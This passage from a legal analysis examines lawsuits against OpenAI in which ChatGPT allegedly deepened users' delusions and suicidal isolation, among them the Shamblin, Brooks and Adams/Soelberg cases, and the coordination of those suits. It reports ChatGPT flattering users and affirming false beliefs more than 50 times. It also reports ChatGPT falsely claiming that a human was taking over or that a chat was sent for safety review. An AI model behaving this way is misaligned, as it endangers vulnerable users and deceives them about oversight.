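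The dated messages support the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from his family, because several of its replies came when he was unsure whether to contact them. On 4 July, however, it offered to help him write a short message to his siblings. It is harder to show that ChatGPT caused his death. He had told his parents in 2023 that he had considered suicide in high school, so he does not fit the description in Fortune (2025) of suits over people who "had no prior mental health issues". The complaint also refers repeatedly to AI products in the plural, and OpenAI will want to know what the others were and what they told him.

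Parts of the complaint seem to come from the Raine case without enough editing. In the negligence claims, the lawyers refer to Zane's "actual suicide attempts", to "detailed technical instructions" from ChatGPT, and to "vulnerable minor users like Zane". But Zane was 23, and their own narrative doesn't describe an earlier attempt or any such instructions. It describes encouragement and isolation, and the lawyers would have done better to plead only those.

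### Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti

The case closest to the Raines' concerns Amaurie Lacey of Georgia, who was 17 and the only minor among the seven. *Lawsuits Blame ChatGPT for Suicides and Harmful Decisions* (New York Times, 2025) reported that he had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for a month before he died. His father, Cedric Lacey, blames ChatGPT's humanlike design and what Tech Justice Law calls a strategy of releasing powerful AI products "and learning from what happens". He seeks damages and a court order against OpenAI.

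Joshua Enneking, of Florida, was probably 26 when he died, the age given in the lawyers' Tech Justice Law Project press release. The age of 32 also appears in their petition, but that is Hannah Madden's age and looks like a copying error. According to the Times, his mother, Karen Enneking, alleges that he asked ChatGPT what it would take for its reviewers to report a suicide plan to the police. Her case is unusual because, if the chats support this allegation, a jury may have to consider whether OpenAI should have alerted someone, as well as whether its chatbot should have answered differently.

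Kate Fox filed the suit over the death of her husband, Joe Ceccanti, 48, of Oregon. According to Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, he was among ChatGPT's earliest users, had no trouble with it at first, and developed delusions after GPT-4o's release. The Times reported that he became convinced the chatbot was sentient, had a psychotic break in June 2025 and was hospitalized twice before his death in August. The lawyers attribute all four deaths partly to "AI-related delusional disorder", their name for delusions that follow intense chatbot use. Ceccanti's history fits that label much better than Shamblin's, which is mainly of depression and isolation.

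### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks is a 48-year-old father in Ontario, Canada, who founded a recruiting business. He began using ChatGPT in 2023 for emails, recipes and opinions on films. He had no history of mental illness, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. When he remarked that existing mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

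Over the next three weeks, ChatGPT helped him develop a theory in which numbers change over time. It named the theory "chronoarithmics" and told him it might explain some of the deepest mysteries in mathematics. Within a week of his first questions about the theory, it urged him to buy a subscription so they could work "almost like lab partners", and he did. It then claimed the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design* adds that he came to believe the theory could also be used to build a levitation machine.

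Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it told him the discovery was real. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he asked whether it was stuck in a role play, it said no and told him he had cracked encryption keys. It helped him draft warnings to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, suggested that he call himself an independent security researcher on LinkedIn, and told him that a security agency was probably watching him. He spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, forgot to eat and withdrew from his family.

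He stopped believing in the discoveries after he described them to Google's Gemini and was told their chance of being true was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". His lawyers could use that answer as evidence that a safer design existed, but he had given Gemini only a summary, whereas his conversation with ChatGPT had run for weeks. A fairer comparison would give both chatbots the same long history.

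Brooks also has evidence of how ChatGPT behaved across a whole conversation, which few of the other plaintiffs seem to have. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's classifiers, software that scores text for particular traits, on one conversation with more than 200 ChatGPT replies. They flagged 83% of the replies for excessive validation, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that the user was unique. Adler noted that the rates vary between conversations. Like the flagged messages in the Raine case, these scores show that OpenAI could have detected the behavior, but they don't show whether anyone there noticed it.

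Brooks's emails to OpenAI are better evidence of what the company knew. After he tried several times to reach a person, a support agent replied, acknowledging "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement in our systems". Brooks had already been harmed by then, but his episode ended in late May, and Zane Shamblin died on 25 July. The complaint doesn't date the agent's reply. If it was sent before Zane's death, the Shamblins could cite it as proof that OpenAI had received a specific warning.

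The lawyers also treat ChatGPT's apologies to Brooks as evidence that OpenAI knew about his situation. When he confronted it, ChatGPT wrote that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight" and listed what he had been through. The inference is poor because ChatGPT generated the list from his own messages and was also telling him, falsely, that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI's safety team.

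Brooks's main legal difficulty may be the kind of harm he suffered. He seeks compensation for emotional, financial and reputational harm. California product liability law generally covers injury to people and property and leaves purely financial losses to contract law, a distinction the state's Supreme Court drew in *Seely v. White Motor* in 1965. He therefore needs to show that the breakdown itself was an injury and that it caused his other losses.

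### Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin

Hannah Madden, who was 32 when she sued, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to leave her job and cut herself off from her family "under the guise of spiritual awakening", in the words of TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis*. Brooks's complaint includes more about her case by accident. Its closing section calls the plaintiff "Allan Madden", and several paragraphs describe a woman who lost her job and apartment, ran up debts on the chatbot's advice and avoided the police. The lawyers almost certainly copied those paragraphs from Madden's complaint. The coordination petition also mistakenly lists a wrongful death claim in her name, although she is alive.

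Jacob Irwin was 30 and worked in cybersecurity. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his case describes him as someone who used to write code and started using ChatGPT when it came out. He alleges that its flattery brought on delusions, and a headline on his Tech Justice Law case page refers to a belief that he could "bend time". He was hospitalized repeatedly, for a total of 63 days. The hospital records should make his injury easier to prove than Brooks's, though they may also contain other explanations for it.

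### The shared design theory

The lawyers argue that five features of GPT-4o worked together to make users dependent. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), an alert for businesses from the law firm McGuireWoods, singled out the Shamblin complaint as a guide to these new product liability arguments. The examples below come from the Shamblin and Brooks complaints.

| Feature | How it allegedly creates dependence | Shamblin | Brooks |
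|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | ChatGPT saves personal details by default and uses them in later replies | It recalled an earlier dark conversation on his last night | Its follow-up questions drew on interests he had mentioned before |
| Human-like manner | It writes as if it had feelings and a relationship with the user | It told him its concern was "not outta some ai script" | It offered to be a lab partner |
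| Flattery | It agrees with users and praises them | It praised him for ignoring his father | It called his obsession "sacred" |
| Prompts to continue | It ends replies with questions and offers | It invited him to keep talking after the failed handover to a human | It offered a diagram after explaining pi |
| Constant availability | It can take the place of friends and relatives at any hour | It told him "i'm not goin anywhere" | He used it for more than ten hours a day |

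Most of these features have ordinary uses. A good tutor, for example, remembers last week's lesson and asks follow-up questions. The lawyers object to the combination, arguing that the chatbot learns what matters to a user through memory, confirms what the user already believes through flattery, and prompts the user to continue after a friend would have objected or left. In what they call an "echo chamber of one", a person with a false or hopeless belief then hears it repeated back with growing confidence.

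The plaintiffs' best evidence that a design choice made ChatGPT flatter users comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic". It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The dates complicate it, however. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and Brooks's episode began in May, so he has to show that GPT-4o was still too flattering without the update, as his lawyers allege. Timing raises a related problem in every case. The lawyers often contrast the old, businesslike ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, but their petition dates all the deaths and injuries to April 2025 or later. Something besides the launch must explain why these users came to no comparable harm for most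 of a year. The most plausible explanation in the complaints is the expanded memory that OpenAI introduced in April 2025, which let ChatGPT draw on more of what users had told it before. The plaintiffs might do better to concentrate on that change than on the launch.

Both complaints also contain errors that OpenAI could exploit. They define "memory" as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, which is a different phenomenon, usually called memorisation. They also credit "OpenAI's own research" with the finding that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair a quarrel and more convinced that they are right. The words come from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, mostly at Stanford. The finding supports the plaintiffs' theory, but it is outside research from October 2025, so it cannot prove what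 OpenAI knew that spring.

The lawyers' list of five behaviours omits ChatGPT's false claims to have escalated a conversation. It told Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over, and told Brooks that it had sent his conversation for urgent review. OpenAI can defend warmth or memory as things that customers want, but it is hard to think of any benefit in these false claims. Under the consumer-expectations test, a jury would need no expertise to decide that users expect such messages to be true.

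### Why civil suits refer to manslaughter

The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) listed "assisted suicide" and "involuntary manslaughter" among the allegations when it announced the cases, and the report in Fortune applied the same terms to the seven suits as a group. Both are crimes, but these are civil suits, in which private plaintiffs seek money and court orders, and they cannot lead to prison. The three survivors, however, accuse OpenAI of neither crime, and only the Shamblins cite manslaughter.

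The link between the criminal and civil law is negligence per se. California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was negligent if four things are true:

- the defendant broke a statute;
- the breach caused the injury;
- the statute was meant to prevent injuries of that kind;
- the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. The plaintiffs only have to prove the breach to the civil standard, more likely than not, and don't need a conviction.

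The Shamblins rely on two sections of the Penal Code. Section 401(a) makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Section 192(b) covers involuntary manslaughter, including a death caused by a lawful but dangerous act done "without due caution and circumspection". Their lawyers titled the first two claims "Manslaughter" and "Deliberate Aid and Encouragement of Suicide". These look like criminal charges, but the claims are for negligence per se. Tech Justice Law describes the parents as the first to allege that OpenAI and Altman committed manslaughter, but the complaint makes that claim only against the companies.

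IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide* reported that the family accuses ChatGPT of acting as their son's "suicide coach". A human who did that could face prosecution, but ChatGPT is not a legal person, so the lawyers must attribute the offence to the companies that designed it.

The obstacle under section 401 is *McCollum v. CBS*, a 1988 case in which parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's records for their 19-year-old son's suicide. A California appeals court ruled against them, holding that the crime requires active and intentional participation in the events leading to the death. A chatbot that answers one person all night after he has disclosed his plans comes much closer to participation than a record does. But intention is still missing, because the Shamblins' evidence about OpenAI's state of mind concerns design decisions made months before that night by people who had probably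 never heard of Zane.

Manslaughter requires criminal negligence, meaning conduct so careless as to be reckless, but not an intention to kill. Negligence per se is therefore an odd shortcut, because a jury that found OpenAI had committed either offence would already have found more than the ordinary negligence claims require.

The criminal statutes may help the family in other ways. A finding of recklessness would support punitive damages, which the lawyers request under both claims. In the manslaughter claim, the lawyers also allege that ChatGPT "overwhelmed Zane Shamblin's free will", which addresses the rule in *Tate v. Canonica* that a suicide breaks the chain of causation if the person could have controlled the impulse. But elsewhere they stress that his decision was "not set in stone" and that he kept looking for reasons to delay. That makes it more likely that a different reply would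 have saved him, but also easier for OpenAI to argue that he could still choose.

### The mission in the Shamblin and Brooks complaints

Both complaints refer to OpenAI's mission in nearly the same words as the Raines', including the accusation that the charity betrayed its "core safety mission". In the Shamblin complaint, the company's history appears under the heading "OpenAI Abandoned Its Safety Mission to Win the AI Race". Brooks's complaint uses the same heading without the word "Mission".

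The lawyers quote the same two phrases about the mission as the Raines, on benefiting "all of humanity" and owing a "primary fiduciary duty" to it, and they misdate the charter in the same way. They also describe OpenAI's founding purpose as keeping a powerful technology away from companies that answer to shareholders. Neither complaint mentions the tax returns or quotes the version of the mission that includes "safely".

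The seven suits differ from the Raines' complaint in their account of 2019, when OpenAI added its for-profit arm. The Raines' complaint alleges that the mission changed that year. The seven suits allege that Altman created the new structure "while preserving its original mission", with the charity in control and a cap on investors' profits. In their account, which fits the documents better, OpenAI kept its stated purpose and then failed to live up to it. This also makes the exact wording less important, since the alleged betrayal took place while the wording stayed the same.

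The complaints are less reliable on the later restructuring. According to both, Altman's December 2024 proposal would have ended the charity's oversight, and the Shamblins' lawyers add that the defendants "never disclosed this fact to the public". OpenAI had published the proposal in a post on 27 December. Brooks's complaint has a footnote acknowledging the October 2025 news that the charity would keep control, but the Shamblins' complaint has no such correction.

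None of Brooks's five claims mentions the mission, and neither do the Shamblins' claims over manslaughter, aiding suicide, defective design and failure to warn. When the lawyers need a promise that users relied on, they cite what OpenAI's marketing told customers about the product. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a safe tool, that Zane would not have paid for it if he had known the truth, and that Brooks lost his subscription fees through deceptive business practices. Nothing in either complaint suggests that Zane or Brooks had ever read OpenAI's mission.

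### OpenAI's response and its new safeguards

OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It added that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress, calm conversations and guide people towards real-world support.

Most of the safeguards OpenAI pointed to were recent. In early August 2025 it began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. In a blog post on the day the Raines sued, it promised stronger protection in long conversations, easier access to emergency services and ways to reach a trusted contact. In September it added parental controls, which alert parents if the system detects that a teenager may be in acute distress. In October it updated its default model with advice from more than 170 clinicians, and reported that unsatisfactory replies in mental health conversations had fallen by 65% to 80%. It withdrew GPT-4o from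 ChatGPT in February 2026.

Parental controls could have helped only Amaurie Lacey. For the adults, the important changes are to the model's replies and its handling of long conversations. In the October announcement, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which the lawyers convert to more than a million people a week. That estimate makes such conversations foreseeable, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT makes them worse.

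OpenAI may also rely on its terms of use, which require arbitration and limit its liability to $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. The lawyers in both complaints argue that these terms are void because the sign-up page hides them in faint text above a large "Continue" button. They describe the page as it was in October 2025, but Zane and Brooks both started using ChatGPT two years earlier, so the lawyers will need to find out what the page looked like then. Zane's parents can also argue that they never agreed to any terms themselves.

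The new safeguards could help the plaintiffs. California bars plaintiffs from using a defendant's later repairs to prove negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict liability. The families could therefore support their design defect claims by presenting the October update as evidence that a safer ChatGPT was possible. OpenAI would probably answer that the methods behind the update did not exist when Zane Shamblin and the others were using GPT-4o.

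## The Greenwich murder-suicide: a victim who was not the user

Suzanne Adams, who was 83 and lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, never used ChatGPT. Her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, used it for hundreds of hours. On 5 August 2025 he beat and strangled her in the home they shared, then killed himself.

Both estates are suing OpenAI, in different courts. Adams's lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), describe her case as the first wrongful death suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. In the Raine case and the seven suits of November 2025, the person harmed was the ChatGPT user. Adams's estate has to show that OpenAI is liable to someone who had no dealings with it, for a crime another person committed.

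### What ChatGPT allegedly told Soelberg about his mother

*Lyons v. Open AI Foundation*, a case page by Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, describes him as a married father of two with a long career whose mental health declined from 2018, years before ChatGPT existed. He divorced, drank heavily and showed suicidal behaviour. Later he turned to ChatGPT for "consolation and advice".

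Much of the public evidence comes from hours of video that Soelberg posted on YouTube, in which he scrolled through his chats. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, reported that ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill and had been chosen for a divine purpose. It agreed that his mother was monitoring him, that a printer in the house was a surveillance device, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. It also told him that he had "awakened" it into consciousness, and the two professed love for each other.

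Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT added delivery drivers, police officers and friends to the list of enemies, and found threats in the names on soda cans. Soelberg's estate alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT told him he had correctly uncovered a global plot to fake an alien invasion, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

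In one exchange on the Hagens Berman page, Soelberg wrote that he had kept resisting ChatGPT's claims that he was a genius, and that the glory was God's. ChatGPT thanked him, then described a thousand people walking down a street, of whom only one stops to read the label on some wiring and traces it to "a divine directive". It told Soelberg that he was that person, treating his modesty as more proof that he was special.

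According to the same page, ChatGPT "convinced and encouraged" Soelberg to kill his mother, but Collins and colleagues noted that the public chats contain no specific conversation about him killing her or himself. Adams's estate says OpenAI has declined to provide the full history, so the estate's lawyers are working from the chats Soelberg chose to publish. He may well have left out replies that challenged him. The allegation that ChatGPT never suggested a mental health professional therefore rests on an incomplete record, and the missing chats could help either side.

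### Two estates in two courts

| | First County Bank v. OpenAI | Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Estate | Suzanne Adams | Stein-Erik Soelberg |
| Plaintiff | First County Bank, her executor | Emily Lyons, administrator of his estate |
| Court | San Francisco Superior Court (state) | Northern District of California (federal) |
| Filed | 11 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
| Main question | Did ChatGPT contribute to her killing? | Did ChatGPT contribute to his suicide? |
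| Defendants | OpenAI companies, Sam Altman, Microsoft, 20 unnamed employees and investors | OpenAI companies, Sam Altman, 20 unnamed employees and investors |

Both estates bring the same seven causes of action as the Raines, and repeat their allegation that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing.

Only Adams's estate is suing Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner. It alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". To win on that claim, the estate will probably have to show that Microsoft knew about the testing and could have delayed the launch.

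The federal suit resembles the other suicide cases because Soelberg was the user. The state suit raises the new problem of a victim who was not the user. It is now part of the coordinated proceeding, which the bank opposed joining.

### Whether OpenAI owed Adams a duty

California's Supreme Court answered much of this question for strict liability in 1969. In *Elmore v. American Motors*, a car's drive shaft came loose and the car hit another vehicle. The court held that the people in the other vehicle could sue the maker although they had bought nothing from it. It reasoned that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than customers, who can at least inspect a product or choose a different one. Adams's lawyers make the same point, writing that she had "no ability to protect herself from a danger she could not see". If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, the fact that she did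 not use it should not block the design claim.

A failure-to-warn claim fits Adams's case less well. An on-screen warning would have reached Soelberg, who by then allegedly trusted only ChatGPT. To help Adams, a warning would have had to reach her or someone close to her.

Negligence is more contested. California law does not normally require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's crime, but it makes an exception for special relationships. In the best-known example, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

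OpenAI's public statement on the Adams suit did not address the merits. Two later cases show its position on bystanders more clearly. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. On 7 December it made a similar argument about a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, quotes OpenAI as denying that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens a readily identifiable person.

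Adams's case only partly fits *Tarasoff*, from what is public. She was much easier to identify than the victims of a mass shooting, because ChatGPT and Soelberg had discussed her by name or as his mother. But the public chats contain no threat against her, though the full history might.

Her estate has a way around *Tarasoff*, however. The rule against a general duty to rescue does not protect those who create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, which had created the risk by urging its listeners on. The court also rejected a free speech defence. The same issue has come up in the Florida case, where a victim's widow argues that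 the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The estate makes this kind of allegation the core of its case, accusing OpenAI of building a chatbot that persuaded an unstable man that his mother was an enemy. That is a stronger claim than an accusation that OpenAI failed to call the police, provided the evidence shows that ChatGPT strengthened his belief rather than merely repeating it.

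In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI argues in its defence that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. By contrast, Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT did not decline to "engage in delusional content" with Soelberg. A similar count from his full chat history would test the estate's claim.

Other people who never used ChatGPT have since sued over what its users did. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a woman alleged GPT-4o had helped her former boyfriend stalk her by writing false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. The complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), adds a claim of negligent entrustment, which makes someone liable for giving a dangerous thing to a person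 they should know is unfit to have it, such as a car to a drunk driver. That claim depends on what OpenAI knew about the particular user, and nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI had noticed Soelberg.

### Whether Soelberg's crime breaks the chain of causation

Even a careless company can escape liability if a later event was so independent that the law treats it as the real cause. A deliberate crime often counts as such an event, but not if the risk of that crime was part of what made the company's conduct careless. For instance, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can still be liable when a burglar gets in.

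The outcome may therefore depend on how a court describes the risk. If OpenAI's alleged fault was creating a chatbot that tells paranoid people who their enemies are, violence against one of those enemies is an obvious danger, but a killing seems a remote consequence if the fault was excessive flattery.

Adams's lawyers prefer the first description, alleging that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to challenge false premises and to stay engaged even when conversations involved "imminent real-world harm". That phrase suggests OpenAI had considered that conversations could precede violence, but it doesn't show that OpenAI expected ChatGPT's agreement with users to contribute to it.

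OpenAI can cite *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), in which a driver using Apple's FaceTime video app crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple should have locked the app for drivers, using a method it had patented. A California appeals court ruled that Apple owed the family no duty and that the phone's design was not the legal cause of their injuries. The case is awkward for the estate because it also involved a popular product, a victim who wasn't using it and a safeguard the maker could have added. It differs in that FaceTime only distracted the driver, while ChatGPT allegedly gave Soelberg his reason to attack.

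The same difference weakens the analogy with violent entertainment. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court applying Kentucky law rejected claims that video games, a film and websites had led a 14-year-old to shoot his classmates, because his reaction to them was too unusual to foresee. Those companies had offered everyone the same material, whereas ChatGPT wrote its replies for Soelberg and adapted them over months to what he had told it, including about his mother.

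His earlier illness could help either side. OpenAI could argue that he might have become violent without ChatGPT, though his own estate describes him as "more than ready to believe" the delusional world ChatGPT created. The estates can answer that ChatGPT only had to be a substantial factor, and that constant agreement was dangerous for a user in his condition.

Even if Adams's estate proves causation, a jury could put most of the blame on her son, and OpenAI could then owe much less than the full award. Under a law California voters passed in 1986, a defendant generally pays only its own share of damages for non-financial losses, such as the loss of a relative's companionship. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), an appeals court let a bar with poor security use that law to shift most of the blame for a shooting to the gunman.

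*Tate v. Canonica*, the decision on suicide and negligence, is an obstacle for Soelberg's estate, but evidence of psychosis could show that he was unable to control the impulse to kill himself. Lyons will also have to ask a jury for damages on behalf of a man who killed his mother.

### Seeborg's ruling of 13 April 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's suit or pause it until the state courts resolved the Adams case. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision, which lets federal judges defer to a substantially similar state case in exceptional circumstances. OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of forum shopping (choosing courts for tactical advantage) and of seeking to recover twice for the same events.

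Judge Richard Seeborg refused both requests in an order on 13 April. The test was whether there was "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in the federal one, and he found that there was. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that none of the other factors he considered favoured OpenAI. He noted that duplicate proceedings are common and that federal courts regularly handle negligence and product liability. He also wrote that OpenAI and the other defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" by treating the doctrine as a requirement to defer.

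Seeborg decided that the suit could continue in his court. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it was defective, or whether it caused either death. Hagens Berman lists the result as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is correct but easy to misread as a ruling on the merits.

His reasoning could still hurt the state case later. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as writing that failure to warn depends on the defendants' knowledge of the risk, which "may not be the same risk" for Soelberg's suicide as for his violence towards Adams. That distinction allowed the federal case to continue. But most of the evidence in the other suits about what OpenAI knew concerns suicidal users. If knowledge of self-harm doesn't establish knowledge of danger to others, Adams's estate will need separate evidence that OpenAI knew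 of that danger.

The federal case has since passed to Judge William H. Orrick. As of late November 2026, Hagens Berman's timeline listed no ruling after the April order and no decision on a motion testing the claims themselves. The February coordination order had halted the state suit before any such decision. The two courts could reach different conclusions about the same chats. If OpenAI lost in one court on an issue common to both cases, the other estate might be able to hold it to that finding, but a win over one estate would not ordinarily bind the other.

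### Safety promises in the two complaints

Neither the press coverage of the two complaints nor the lawyers' summaries mention OpenAI's mission statement. Edelson PC wrote the Adams complaint as well as the Raines', so it may have reused the Raine complaint's background passage about a "core safety mission". But reporters and lawyers single out the accusations that Altman "personally overrode safety objections" and that OpenAI "rushed through or ignored" its internal safety protocols. These allegations concern conduct, so they could support negligence whatever OpenAI had written about its purpose.

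Adams's estate would find it especially hard to rely on a broken promise. There is no sign that she read OpenAI's marketing or mission statement, and she bought nothing from the company, which makes even the unfair competition claim look doubtful. Soelberg's estate is better placed if he paid for ChatGPT.

Unlike product marketing, the mission refers to humanity and not just to customers, so both the old wording and the new include people like Adams. But the duty her lawyers are trying to establish comes from the danger they say OpenAI created, and would exist under either wording.

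## The coordinated proceeding and the suits added in January 2026

Four suits reached Judge Stephen Murphy after the November petition to put the California cases before one judge. The first was First County Bank's suit over the killing of Suzanne Adams, and the others were Gray, DeCruise and Jacquez. Notice of the Jacquez suit arrived the day before Murphy's hearing on the petition, at the end of January 2026.

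### Gray, DeCruise and Jacquez

Stephanie Gray sued in Los Angeles over the death of her son, Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in the autumn of 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT described death to him as peaceful and rewrote *Goodnight Moon*, a picture book he had loved as a child, as a lullaby about suicide. Gordon died after OpenAI admitted on 26 August that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. This may help her case, because OpenAI can hardly argue that it did not yet know of the problem.

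Darian DeCruise, a college student in Georgia, sued in San Diego. He alleges that ChatGPT told him he was meant for greatness and encouraged him to cut himself off from other people, and that he then had a psychotic breakdown. John Jacquez, who also survived, sued in Alameda County and alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. Both cases resemble those of Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin more than the Raines' case.

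Murphy left out a fifth late suit, Taylor Rose Knowlton's, for lack of proper notice, but wrote that the petitioners could raise it again with the judge who would run the proceeding.

### What Murphy ordered, and who wanted it

California courts can coordinate complex suits that raise a common question but are pending in different counties. One judge then supervises the exchange of evidence and decides the legal motions. Unlike the claims in a class action, the suits remain separate, and each plaintiff must still prove an injury and can have a separate trial.

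The lawyers for the seven November plaintiffs relied on *McGhan Medical v. Superior Court* (1992) in their petition to California's Judicial Council. That case concerned about 600 suits over breast implants. The implants differed in maker and design, and some patients were also suing their doctors, but an appeals court held that these differences were no reason to refuse coordination. The ChatGPT suits had much more in common, since the first eight all concerned GPT-4o and nearly the same defendants. The lawyers estimated that trial preparation would require deposing at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

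Murphy heard the petition in the Superior Court of California on 30 January and granted it in writing on 3 February. He recommended San Francisco as the site and named the First Appellate District as the court to review rulings in the coordinated proceeding. If that court publishes an opinion on whether ChatGPT is a product, trial courts throughout California will have to follow it unless another appeals court disagrees.

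OpenAI and Altman supported the petition, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. Edelson PC represents both opponents, which explains why Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported objections from a single plaintiffs' lawyer.

The Raines probably had the most to lose from a delay. When the petitioners argued on 14 November that all eight cases were in their infancy, no defendant had answered any of the complaints. OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint eleven days later, so by the hearing the argument fitted the newer suits better than the Raines' case.

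Coordination meant that OpenAI's staff would be questioned once and the company would get one set of rulings on its defences. It also brought a pause, as Murphy stayed all twelve suits until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had already filed a motion to halt proceedings, and Murphy cancelled the 19 February hearing on it because his order made the hearing unnecessary. During the stay, the lawyers could not file motions over evidence or continue their disputes about the complaints, but they still had to discuss outstanding requests for documents in good faith.

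Later that month, Willison, Ebrahim and Gioino wrote about OpenAI's mission and linked the removal of "safely" to the accusations in the twelve suits. The stay was in force at the time, and no court had ruled on the merits of any of the suits.

### Why the counts differ

Press reports put the number of coordinated suits at 10, 12 or 13. Daily Journal's figure of 13, published the day before Murphy signed his order, probably includes Knowlton. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) used the order's figure of 12.

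The lowest figure, ten, comes from a later step. Murphy decided only whether the suits belonged together, and the Judicial Council then had to arrange for a judge to run the proceeding. *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on 12 March that the council had agreed to coordinate "an initial batch of 10". "Initial" suggests that some of the twelve were still to be added, but does not indicate which.

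Seven of the twelve suits are about deaths. The Raine, Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking and Fox families, Gray, and First County Bank brought those. Madden, Brooks, Irwin, DeCruise and Jacquez are suing over harm to themselves, so MLex was wrong to describe all twelve as wrongful death suits.

### Judge Schulman's proceeding

Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the coordinated proceeding by the summer. On 4 August 2026 he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, with four co-lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee. According to MLex, he told them to work "collaboratively and without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they did not. The plaintiffs' firms had already disagreed over whether to have a joint proceeding.

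One of the co-leads is Rachel Lanier, whose firm represents the Shamblins. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* notes that she had recently helped lead the trial of *KGM v. Meta*, in which a jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube over social media addiction. That case also challenged the design of an online service used by millions, so it is the closest model the ChatGPT plaintiffs have for a trial.

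Leadership teams in such proceedings often write a master complaint, which collects the allegations common to every suit. The judge may then choose a few suits for early test trials, and both sides use the verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth. The petitioners argued that settlements in mass litigation almost always follow some kind of coordination.

The choice of test cases would matter a great deal. The plaintiffs would probably want to start with Adam Raine's or Amaurie Lacey's case, because a jury is likely to expect more protection for a child than for an adult. OpenAI might prefer Brooks's case, because his losses are partly financial and he recovered from his delusion within weeks.

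### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

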